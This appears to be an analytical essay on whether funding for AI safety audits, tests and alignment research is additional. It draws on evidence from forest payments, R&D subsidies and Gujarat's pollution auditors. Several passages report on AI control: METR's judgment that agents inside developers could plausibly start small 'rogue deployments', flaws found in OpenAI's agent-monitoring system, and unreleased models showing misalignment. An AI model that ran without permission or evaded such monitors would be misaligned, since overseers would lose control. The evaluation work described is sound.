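Suppose that an outside audit costs $2 million and that a charity offers to pay for one at each of ten developers. These numbers are invented. Six developers have already promised an audit, and all six apply. One of the four that have promised nothing also applies, and it would not have had an audit without the charity's money. The charity pays $14 million for seven audits. The number of additional audits depends on how many of the six developers would have kept their promises with their own money.

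| Promises kept without payment | Additional audits | Additional share | Cost per additional audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 14% | $14 million |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | 29% | $7 million |
| 3 of 6 | 4 | 57% | $3.5 million |
| 0 of 6 | 7 | 100% | $2 million |

In every row, the charity would see seven applications and seven finished audits. It could learn more by waiting until the deadline for the promises had passed and then paying only where no auditor had arrived. But any developer that had not kept its promise would go without an audit in the meantime, and others might break their promises on purpose once they knew that a charity would pay.

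The charity could also refuse every company that had promised an audit. It would then spend $2 million on one audit that was certainly additional, but any of the other six companies that broke its promise would go unaudited. Companies would learn that promising an audit disqualifies them from getting a free one, and might promise less next time.

A better offer would pay for something the companies haven't already promised. The Accord's deadlines only cover hiring an auditor, so the charity could offer each of the six developers $500,000 to have the audit finished and published by June. If all six accepted and two would have met that date anyway, the charity would spend $3 million to get four reports that would otherwise have come later or stayed private. That is $750,000 per report. The estimate still depends on guessing what the companies had planned, but a wrong guess would waste less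 money because the payment is smaller.

### Where the comparison with forests is weak

Economists could study forest payments because thousands of landowners made separate decisions, but the Accord has only six signatories. If a government chose three of them at random to pay, there would be 20 possible selections. Even if the payments had no effect, all three paid companies would do better than all three unpaid ones in one selection out of 20. That result would only just meet the usual standard of statistical significance, and any weaker result would fall short of it.

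The unpaid companies would not stay a fair comparison for long either. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, so what one learned from a paid test could soon reach the others. Comparing the six with each other also cannot show what the Accord itself achieved, since they all signed it on the same day.

Researchers could count models instead of companies, and Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models. But models from one company share staff, training methods and managers, so these reports contain far less information than 78 independent cases would. A developer could let a funder choose at random which of its models get an extra test. This would show whether the test leads to fixes, but not whether the developer would have paid for the test without the funder.

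The average effect of payments also matters less when there are so few developers. A farmer who refuses a contract and clears ten hectares barely affects a national programme, but if one of six AI developers refuses and its model causes a disaster, the good behaviour of the other five may not help much.

The baseline also changes much faster than it does for forests. In less than three months from mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, six companies signed the Accord, METR's team began to get its new access, and the signatories accepted deadlines for hiring auditors. A fund that had measured its baseline in August and started paying for outside evaluation in September could have claimed that it caused all of this, because its baseline would have been badly out of date within weeks.

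Safety grants are also small compared with the sums large developers raise. Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The Alignment Project's entire £27 million is roughly a thousandth of that $30 billion. If postponing a release by a week would cost a developer $100 million, a $2 million grant won't persuade it to wait, just as a low payment won't stop a landowner from clearing land that is profitable to clear. The grant might pay for a test that would take two engineers a month and not delay the release, and it would make much more difference to a small developer or a university group.

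Finally, a developer's safety effort is harder to observe than forest cover. Economists who disagreed about Costa Rica could examine satellite images of the same forest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the company had removed evidence behind them, but readers can't check the conclusions against that evidence. Estimating what a company would have spent on safety without a grant would draw on budgets and plans that are probably just as confidential.

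Gray Swan's tracker is the closest equivalent to a satellite image, because outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help. It cannot cover unreleased models, and a low cheating rate doesn't show how many people it took to achieve, or what the developer would have done if someone else had offered to pay.

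## Paying for research: new work, replaced budgets and new labels

A research grant can produce a finished project and accurate accounts without increasing the total amount of research. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on alignment research, employing 20 people at $500,000 each. A foundation then gives it $2 million for alignment.

| What the developer does | Alignment spending it reports | People doing alignment research |
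|---|---|---|
| Hires four more researchers | $12 million | 24 |
| Moves $2 million of its own money to other work (substitution) | $10 million | 20 |
| Counts four product engineers as alignment researchers, with the same duties as before (relabelling) | $12 million | 20 |
| Raises its researchers' pay by a fifth | $12 million | 20 |

Only the new hires add research. The foundation might notice substitution because total spending stays flat, but relabelling and higher pay produce the same total as hiring. Forest studies can't show how common these responses are, since landowners don't have research budgets. Economists have asked how common they are when governments subsidize business research and development (R&D).

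### Two answers about one American programme

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982. It makes large US agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. A firm first competes for a Phase 1 award, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to test an idea. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 award, worth up to $1 million, to develop it.

Wallsten (2000) found that the grants replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Firms that do a lot of research also win more grants, so simply comparing winners with other firms would make the programme look more effective than it is. Wallsten therefore used differences in the agencies' SBIR budgets. Agencies have to spend the money, so a firm whose field falls under a well-funded agency tends to win more awards, whatever its own plans.

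As Wallsten explains in *The R&D Boondoggle*, the data covered 513 firms in the early 1990s, but only the 81 with publicly traded shares had to disclose their research spending. Each Phase 2 award of about $500,000 went with a cut of about $530,000 in the firm's own spending:

*change in total research = grant + change in the recipient's own spending*

That is a fall of $30,000 ($500,000 − $530,000). The estimate is less precise than "dollar for dollar" suggests. Its t-statistic of 2.30 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $70,000 to $990,000, so the firms may have replaced as little as a seventh of each award. The estimate would also be biased if firms working for the best-funded agencies had other reasons to cut research in those years.

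*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied firms that applied for Department of Energy awards and reached a much more favourable answer. A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent in an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a report for the department, found that winners also had about 19 percent more employees than they would have had otherwise. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250 percent.

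Wallsten's and Howell's findings conflict less than they seem to. Wallsten studied the larger Phase 2 awards, and Howell found that these had no significant effect on employment, pay or revenue. The awards did double weighted patents, but the effect was smaller and not significant when the sample included previous winners. Wallsten's spending data also covered only publicly traded firms, which can usually raise money more easily than the startups for which Howell found the largest effects.

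Repeat winners may explain more of the gap. In Howell's data, each earlier award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20 percent, and 61 of Wallsten's 513 firms had won more than ten awards each in three years. But Howell did not observe research budgets or how firms used the grants, so the results show that Phase 1 money changed what happened to the firms, but not whether some of it replaced money they would have spent on the same project.

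### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Howell could estimate the counterfactual because of how the Department of Energy chooses winners. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, 11 on average, without knowing how many will receive money. A separate office then sets the number of awards, 1.7 on average, based mainly on its budget. A second-place firm may therefore win in one competition and lose in another for reasons unrelated to its proposal. Aspelund and Russo similarly compared farmland bids just above and below a cut-off score.

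Suppose an alignment fund scores proposals out of 100 and can afford those with 70 or more. A proposal that scores 71 is probably no better than one that scores 69, since other reviewers could easily have reversed the order. Twenty proposals fall just above the line and 20 just below it. Two years later, 16 of the funded teams have done the research they proposed, but so have 9 of the unfunded teams, using other money. Those nine provide the estimate of what the funded teams would have done without the grant:

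*effect at the cut-off = 16/20 − 9/20 = 7/20, or 35 percent*

The fund could truthfully report 16 completed projects, but only about seven of them were additional. With so few teams, the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about 7 to 63 percent. Howell, by comparison, had more than 4,500 firms. Widening the band of scores brings in more teams, but also greater differences in quality. To account for these differences, researchers fit a trend to the outcomes on each side of the cut-off and measure the jump between the two trends at that point.

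The result applies only to proposals near the funding cutoff. The highest-scoring teams probably had the best chance of finding money elsewhere, so fewer of their grants may have paid for additional work. A fund deciding whether to expand mostly needs to know about proposals near the cutoff, because those are the ones it would fund with a larger budget.

The comparison can also overstate the effect of funding if funded teams hire staff from unfunded ones. When a funded team hires one researcher from an unfunded team, the gap in staff between them grows by two, but the field gains no researchers.

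To use this method, an AI safety funder would need to keep:

- every proposal's score, recorded before anyone sets the cut-off, and a note of each case in which the panel departed from the ranking
- the names of rejected applicants, with permission to contact them later
- each applicant's staff, budget and other grant applications at the time it applied
- the same later information about winners and losers, including who worked on the question, how much money and computing power they used, what they published and whether a developer adopted it

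Wallsten criticised the official SBIR evaluations for surveying only winners, who are unlikely to admit that they didn't need the money. He suggested that agencies disclose who had narrowly lost, or fund a few rejected proposals at random and turn down a few good ones. Confidentiality makes even disclosure difficult. Howell had to become an unpaid employee of the Department of Energy to use its rankings. An AI safety funder could avoid this problem by asking applicants to consent to disclosure on the application form.

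### Why large companies replace more of their own money

Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, applied the cut-off method to a Czech programme and also had data on firms' research spending. Among firms with fewer than 250 employees, each koruna of subsidy led to about 2.3 koruna of additional research spending. In large firms, the subsidy replaced the firms' own money.

An earlier version, *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2023), suggests why. Small firms find it harder to borrow, so a grant can pay for a project they could not otherwise afford. A large firm runs many projects and can seek a grant for one it already plans to do. Staff at a leading AI developer can likewise pick the project in next year's research plan that best fits the call for proposals and apply for money to do it.

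The small Czech firms spent more on research, but Bajgar and Srholec found no effect on patents, employment or longer-term productivity. The subsidies were small compared with most firms' total business, so the study would probably have missed a modest improvement.

*The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of studies across countries for Finland's Labour Institute for Economic Research. Most found that grants and tax credits increase total research spending, but the effects on innovation and productivity are less certain. Fornaro also warns that journals may be more likely to publish favourable results.

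Two pooled analyses try to correct for that bias. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* combined 52 studies and rejected the idea that subsidies reduce firms' own spending, but found "no evidence of substantial additionality". *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (2022) estimated that $1 of support adds 7.5 cents to private research spending.

This sounds worse than it is for grants, because economists in this field often use "additionality" to mean private spending on top of the subsidy. If a firm receives $1 and keeps its own research budget unchanged, the extra private spending is zero, but total research spending still rises by $1. If the firm also added 7.5 cents of its own, the total increase would be about $1.08. By the definition used for forests, a grant that replaces none of the firm's own spending is fully additional.

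Estimates for tax credits vary more. Fornaro cites a study of 23 countries where each dollar of lost tax revenue produced about 24 cents of research in the short run, and studies of American firms and small Canadian firms where it produced more than a dollar. An international comparison that Fornaro co-wrote found that credits work best when they reward only increases in spending, as ARI's proposed credit for AI safety research would. But these studies generally measure the research that companies report, and a tax credit gives companies a reason to report more.

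### Research that exists only in the accounts

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of this reported research was relabelled. China's InnoCom programme lowers a company's profit tax rate to 15 percent if its research spending passes a set share of its sales and it meets some other conditions. From 2008 the normal rate was 25 percent, and the threshold was 3 percent of sales for large companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones. Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million, and spends 2.9 percent of sales on research. By reporting another 1 million yuan of research, it could cut its tax bill by about 10 million.

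The researchers had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size but not at the thresholds for other sizes, so the tax break clearly affected what they reported. The researchers then used companies too far from a threshold to respond to estimate how much research companies would have reported without the tax break. Large companies in the affected range reported about 25 percent more research in 2011 than this estimate.

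Chen and colleagues checked whether companies were relabelling other costs as research. Chinese companies record research under administrative expenses, along with items such as business travel and office equipment. Among large companies, other administrative spending fell abruptly just above the research threshold. The drop equalled 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending a company needed to qualify. The researchers then modelled how companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research.

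Some of that may have been honest. A company might really have moved money from administration to research, or started counting research it had overlooked. The other three-quarters was real research, but companies would have done some of it without the tax break.

Something similar happened when American states offered tax credits to angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this research, reports that the number of angel investments rose by about 18 percent, but the credits did not appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. This was partly because company insiders and founders' relatives began to call their usual informal stakes "angel" investments.

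An AI safety funder could copy the Chinese test by asking a developer for its spending on related work, such as product reliability, as well as on safety. If safety spending rises by $40 million while reliability spending falls by about as much, the developer may only have reclassified existing staff. Under ARI's proposed 25 percent credit, that reclassification could be worth $10 million to the company. Chen and colleagues also found that where relabelling is easy, a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit, because inspectors can concentrate on the few companies that claim to have passed it.

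### What counts as safety research

Safety research is especially easy to relabel because much of it also makes models more useful. Customers want a model that follows instructions, admits when it doesn't know something and doesn't delete their files. A developer can truthfully describe the same project as product work to its investors and as safety research to a foundation.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues called one form of this "safetywashing", which means presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety. They combined language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, so a developer could improve its results on those tests just by building a more capable model. They proposed limiting the term "safety research" to goals that researchers can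 measure separately from general ability.

That definition would stop developers from claiming credit for progress they were making anyway, but it could also exclude useful work. A model that is better at noticing its own mistakes may be safer, even if it is also better at mathematics. And a correlation across many models doesn't show that a particular safety project only raised general ability.

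More recent results suggest that general ability doesn't explain everything. Google's models were the best at resisting hidden instructions, but other models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. If general ability explained everything, the same models should have done best on both.

A funder doesn't have to settle all of this dispute, because a project can be real safety research and still not need the money. For example, correcting the travel chatbots in Tsoy's model partly pays for itself. Customers have far less reason to ask for research on whether a model would deceive its testers. The funder therefore needs to ask who else would pay for the project, whatever it is called.

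### Money that goes into salaries

Even when a company spends an entire grant on research, some of the money may only raise researchers' pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Using US survey data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that estimates which ignore this may overstate the effect of research funding by 30 to 50 percent. At 50 percent, a programme that seems to have added $1.5 million of research has added only $1 million. Companies without subsidies also have to pay the higher salaries, so they may do less research.

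Suppose 200 people can do a certain kind of alignment research and each earns $200,000 a year, for a total of $40 million. New funders then add $10 million.

- If nobody else can learn the work within a year, average pay rises to $250,000 and the amount of research stays the same.
- If 25 people join from other fields, research grows by an eighth and average pay rises to about $222,000.
- If 50 people join, research grows by a quarter and pay doesn't change.

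In the first case, funders would get more from training new researchers than from offering larger grants to those already working in the field.

Later evidence is less pessimistic. *Note to Trump*, in The National Interest, reports a study by Moretti and colleagues that used changes in defence research spending to examine industries in wealthy countries and firms in France. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research. This increase reflected more research jobs as well as higher labour costs. However, Fornaro describes another study of wealthy countries in which subsidies raised spending substantially but research employment by less, which could mean that pay rose.

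In *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, Howell and Brown studied firms that had won SBIR grants. The firms raised pay for staff who were there before the award, most for those who had been there longest, but they also hired more people. Howell's explanation is that firms short of cash had paid staff less at first in return for more later. A pay rise may also be additional if it persuades an alignment researcher to turn down a job on a product team. A funder could check by asking where its researchers worked before the grant and which other offers they had.

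### A board seat and a promise of computing power

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and he and one other board member oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

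The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, noted that OpenAI was mostly trying to advance the state of the art in AI. If OpenAI had put a fifth of the grant into safety (an invented share), the grant would have paid for $6 million of safety work and $24 million of work on more capable AI. If other donors would have given the same $30 million anyway, the grant would not have increased spending on either.

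The grant is therefore easier to defend as the price of a board seat than as research funding. As a payment for the seat, it had an additional effect only if OpenAI would not have invited Karnofsky without the money and the board made different decisions because he was there. In 2019, while the grant was still running, OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise money from investors. Karnofsky may have influenced the terms, but outsiders can't know what the board would have decided without him.

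In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned, and Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving the team and folding it into its broader research.

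The team never received the promised computing power, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Quartz, summarising that report, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's questions.

Nobody outside OpenAI had paid for this promise, but a funder who relied on it could have made an expensive mistake. A foundation that considered buying computing time for the team in late 2023, and believed OpenAI, would have decided the team had plenty and spent its money elsewhere. If Kahn's sources are right, the team was short of chips, and outside help might have added a lot unless managers had responded by giving the team even less.

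OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while alignment's share of its computing power shrank, because it promised a fixed amount, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, that amount would have been about 2 percent of the total two years later.

When a company folds a safety team into other departments, outsiders lose even this rough measure. The researchers may continue the same work under another name, or keep their job titles and do something else. To find out whether the safety work continued, a funder would have to follow the people and their projects.

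### Paying researchers outside the companies

The UK's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI is contributing about £5.6 million, pays for research outside the large developers. Once OpenAI has donated the money, its managers can't move it to a product team. OpenAI might otherwise have spent the same amount on its own alignment research, although the sum is tiny for a company of its size.

How much research OpenAI's contribution added depends on what funding the researchers could have obtained elsewhere. In February 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research, expecting to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good proposals. Suppose OpenAI's money allows the Alignment Project to fund 12 more projects, four of which another funder would have supported. The other eight are clearly additional. Funding the four frees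 up the second funder's money, which may pay for four other good projects. But if that funder already has more money than good proposals, the money goes unspent, and OpenAI's funding of those four projects adds no research.

Some pledges are too broad for a calculation like this. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to what it called AI resilience, without saying how much would go to each. Until the foundation names projects, nobody can work out how much of the money will pay for safety research, let alone how much of that research would have happened anyway.

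University researchers can also relabel existing work. A professor who already studies how to prove that software is free of errors may call the next project alignment research without changing it. But a grant that persuades the professor to work on AI systems instead produces additional work, even if the university pays the same salary either way. Reviewers can check for relabeling by comparing the proposal with the applicant's recent papers and unfunded applications, which is much easier than examining a developer's confidential research plan.

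The wording of the call for proposals also affects who applies. Howell and colleagues compared two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In competitions on narrowly specified topics, winning had no measurable effect on the military's adoption of a firm's technology, the firm's chance of raising venture capital or its patenting. Winning increased all three in open competitions, where firms could propose anything the Air Force might need. The open competitions attracted newer firms with less experience of defence contracts, but they also worked better among firms that entered both kinds. An open call for safety research might similarly attract people and ideas that the funder doesn't know about, but it would also make it easier to relabel existing work.

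Who pays can affect what researchers publish. In another study that Howell describes, American academics whose federal funding fell became about twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents and published fewer papers. This was partly because companies replaced some of the lost money and kept more control over the results. Alignment researchers who take money directly from a developer could face similar restrictions, whereas a pooled public fund can require open publication.

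The evidence on subsidies favours small outside teams over large developers if the aim is additional research. But some research needs access to unreleased models, and developers can use their own results immediately. The business studies don't capture these two advantages. As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of grants to developers are additional and developers use half of the resulting research, while 80 percent of grants to outsiders are additional but developers use only a tenth of the results. Then 15 percent of the grants to developers lead to a change in a product, compared with 8 percent of the grants to outsiders. Nobody has measured the real percentages.

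A funder could try to combine the advantages by paying outside researchers and asking developers to give them access to models and engineers' time. Access is harder to relabel than spending because the researchers know whether they got it.

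## Paying for tests and audits: what is checked and who pays the checker

A funder can specify a test or an audit more precisely than it can specify research, which should make it easier to withhold the money if the work isn't done. Conditionality means defining an action, checking that it was done and withholding money if it wasn't, but many PES programmes skip the last step. In a 2018 survey of 70 schemes, Wunder and colleagues found that 63 percent monitored participants closely, but only 26 percent consistently punished breaches and 48 percent never did.

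Inspections change little if violations have no consequences. Suppose an owner receives $100 a year for a hectare of forest that would earn her $60 as pasture. Inspectors notice 80 percent of illegal clearing, but the agency withholds the payment in only half of the cases they report.

*expected loss from breaking the contract = payment × chance of detection × chance of punishment*

Her expected loss is $100 × 0.8 × 0.5, or $40, so she gains by clearing even though the payment is larger than the profit from pasture. Better inspections alone won't stop her from clearing, because even perfect detection would raise her expected loss only to $50. If the agency punished every breach its inspectors already notice, her expected loss would be $80 and she would keep the trees.

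*Drivers of PES effectiveness* (Saint-Cyr, Védrine and colleagues, 2023) suggests that programmes with several aims, such as raising rural incomes, may tolerate some breaches. A charity that pays an AI developer for tests may also be lenient, because it needs the developer's cooperation for its next project.

Saint-Cyr and colleagues also looked for contract terms that successful schemes share. They collected 110 studies of 149 schemes and recorded whether each result was a statistically significant improvement. An improvement was 50 percentage points more likely when a public body or independent auditor did the monitoring than when the recipients monitored themselves. It was 26 points more likely when monitoring was periodic instead of one-off, but the reported standard error for that figure is 16 points, so the true difference could be zero.

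In a smaller sample of 41 studies that measured additionality, outside monitoring was again associated with better results, but periodic monitoring was associated with worse ones. Nearly every scheme in that sample had periodic monitoring, and the reversal seems to depend on the two schemes that didn't. The finding about outside monitors is more consistent, but it is still only a correlation. An agency that hires independent inspectors may also be better at choosing land, which could explain the better results.

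### Effort, proxy or result

The contract must also specify what the payment is for. A programme meant to clean a river could pay farmers for effort (each day spent planting trees along the bank), for a proxy (each hectare of trees still alive after three years) or for the final result (a measured fall in pollution). If a drought kills the trees, a programme that paid for planting loses its money, whereas a farmer who was to be paid for surviving trees gets nothing. A farmer paid for reduced pollution may get nothing even if the trees survive, because a factory upstream has started polluting the water.

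People charge for taking on such risks. Suppose a month of testing an AI model costs an outside team $100,000 and has a one in four chance of finding a serious fault. A funder that pays for the team's time spends $100,000 a month, while one that pays only for faults has to offer at least $400,000 for each, or the team will lose money on average. The second funder also needs a team that can go months without being paid, since there is a 42 percent chance of finding nothing in the first three. A large company could do that, but a small nonprofit probably couldn't.

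Paying for results also doesn't make them additional. A developer that already knew about a fault could report it as new and collect $400,000. Saint-Cyr and colleagues found that improvements were 11 points more likely in schemes that paid for results, though this was significant only by a lenient standard. These schemes had no higher additionality. However, most of them did not measure results directly. A scheme might multiply the area of a crop by the average amount of carbon such a crop stores, then pay for that estimate.

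A funder of AI safety could pay for at least four things.

| What earns the money | What the funder can check | Who bears most of the risk | How the payment could achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | Timesheets and computer logs | The funder | The testers repeat what the developer has already done |
| A published report | Whether it appeared on time | The funder, once the report is out | The report contains nothing new |
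| A fault found and fixed | Whether the same test still finds the fault | The recipient | The developer already knew about the fault and was about to fix it |
| Fewer incidents | Incident reports, many of them written by the developer | The recipient | The developer reports fewer incidents but has just as many |

The last row is closest to what the public wants but the easiest to abuse. Serious incidents are also rare enough that a developer could avoid one for a year by luck.

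An outside audit is additional only if it reveals something or changes what someone does. Customers and regulators can learn something even from a clean report if the auditor would have reported a fault had there been one. A report from an auditor who approves everybody is worthless, however thorough it looks.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors were approving nearly every factory. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

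Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

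The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the report contained.
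- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73 percent just below it. The engineers found 59 percent above the limit and 19 percent just below it. The auditors had apparently been making up numbers that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

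| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that submitted an audit in the second year | 64% | 70% (difference not significant) |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 83% | About 68% |
| Pollution about six months after the last audit | For comparison | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Readings truly within the limit at that time | For comparison | 2.7 points higher (not significant) |

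False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful at the reformed factories, so the change didn't come from using better firms. Some cheating continued, as auditors at the reformed factories still placed 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14 percent there.

Pollution then fell, mostly in waste water and among the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once. Factories slightly over the limit had less to fear, which would explain why the share of factories complying barely changed. The size of the average fall is less certain than its direction, because a few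 extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest readings reduces the effect from 0.21 standard deviations to between 0.11 and 0.14.

A funder could easily have misread this experiment. The number of audits hardly changed, so a funder counting them could have concluded that the reform did nothing. A funder relying on the auditors' reports could have concluded that it did harm, because auditors reported more pollution at the reformed factories even as those factories were polluting less. Similarly, an AI developer that starts looking harder for misbehaviour in its models will probably report more of it, so a fund that paid developers for reporting fewer incidents would penalise those that looked harder.

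The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing the work if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would have less effect if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. There is some separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy. The pollution they reported at reformed factories rose abruptly, by about 0.26 standard deviations, when those payments began. But the payments began at all the reformed factories at once, so another change at that time could explain the rise.

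### How AI evaluators get money and access

The six companies that have promised to hire auditors can choose their own, as Gujarat's factories could, and Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates Anthropic, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, is also supported by the AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. However, AI companies give it a lot of free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

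An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need a developer's fee, but it still needs the developer to give it access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

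Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion without the access, so the report was probably additional. The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR calls an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could remove their confidential information, and until they approved the use of that information, they could leave the pilot without any announcement. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left before then, readers would not have known. Gujarat's factories had a similar power when they could replace a strict auditor.

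METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced both the option to leave silently and how rarely it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. An evaluator in this position may be honest, but the claims it drops will tend to be the ones its hosts dislike.

METR's donors supply one of the four parts of the Gujarat reform, payment by someone other than the company under audit. The others would require developers to give up more control, by accepting an evaluator chosen by somebody else and letting a second team repeat some of the work without warning. Confidentiality makes these repeat checks harder to arrange. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff,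 so a second team would need its own agreement with the developer. Shared tools can help with other parts of the repeat checks. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has released Hawk, its system for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

Even with developers' consent, the reform would be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, enough to assign them at random, while few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. The college engineers measured the same pollutants at the same pipes and chimneys as the auditors, so a large difference between their readings usually meant that the auditor was wrong. But two competent AI evaluators may reach different conclusions because they asked a model to do different things. Paying them for agreeing with each other would discourage unusual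 tests, which might find problems that standard tests miss.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. Truthful audits reduced pollution because factories feared losing their electricity. A company that gets a bad report under the White House Accord faces no comparable penalty. California and the EU can fine developers, so audits there may have more effect if regulators see the results. Elsewhere, an evaluator has to rely on publicity or on managers who want to fix the problems it finds.

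### Whether outside testing changed anything

Some managers evidently act on reviewers' advice. METR has published its recommendations for OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. This kind of record is much more useful to a funder than a list of completed reviews, because the funder can compare the advice with what happened next.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. METR announced in October 2026 that a pilot exercise had found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described wider monitoring of the company's internal models than the testers had found when they began.

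OpenAI might have widened its monitoring that autumn even without outside testing, because it had other reasons to watch its models more closely. In August, the newsletter thezvi quoted a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The company had recently paused training of its Astra model for two weeks. In September it also signed the Accord, which includes a promise of internal monitoring. A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of the testing and these other events, just as the fall in Costa Rica's deforestation combined the effects of the payments, the ban on clearing and the growth of tourism.

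Engineering plans dated before the tests would be stronger evidence, as would a match between the specific flaws testers reported and the repairs that followed. Testers could also run a small experiment. Suppose they find 20 minor faults, tell the developer about ten chosen at random, and leave a sealed list of the other ten with a third party. Suppose also that, after a month, the developer has fixed eight of the faults it was told about and three of the others.

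*effect of reporting = 8/10 − 3/10 = 5/10, or 50 percent*

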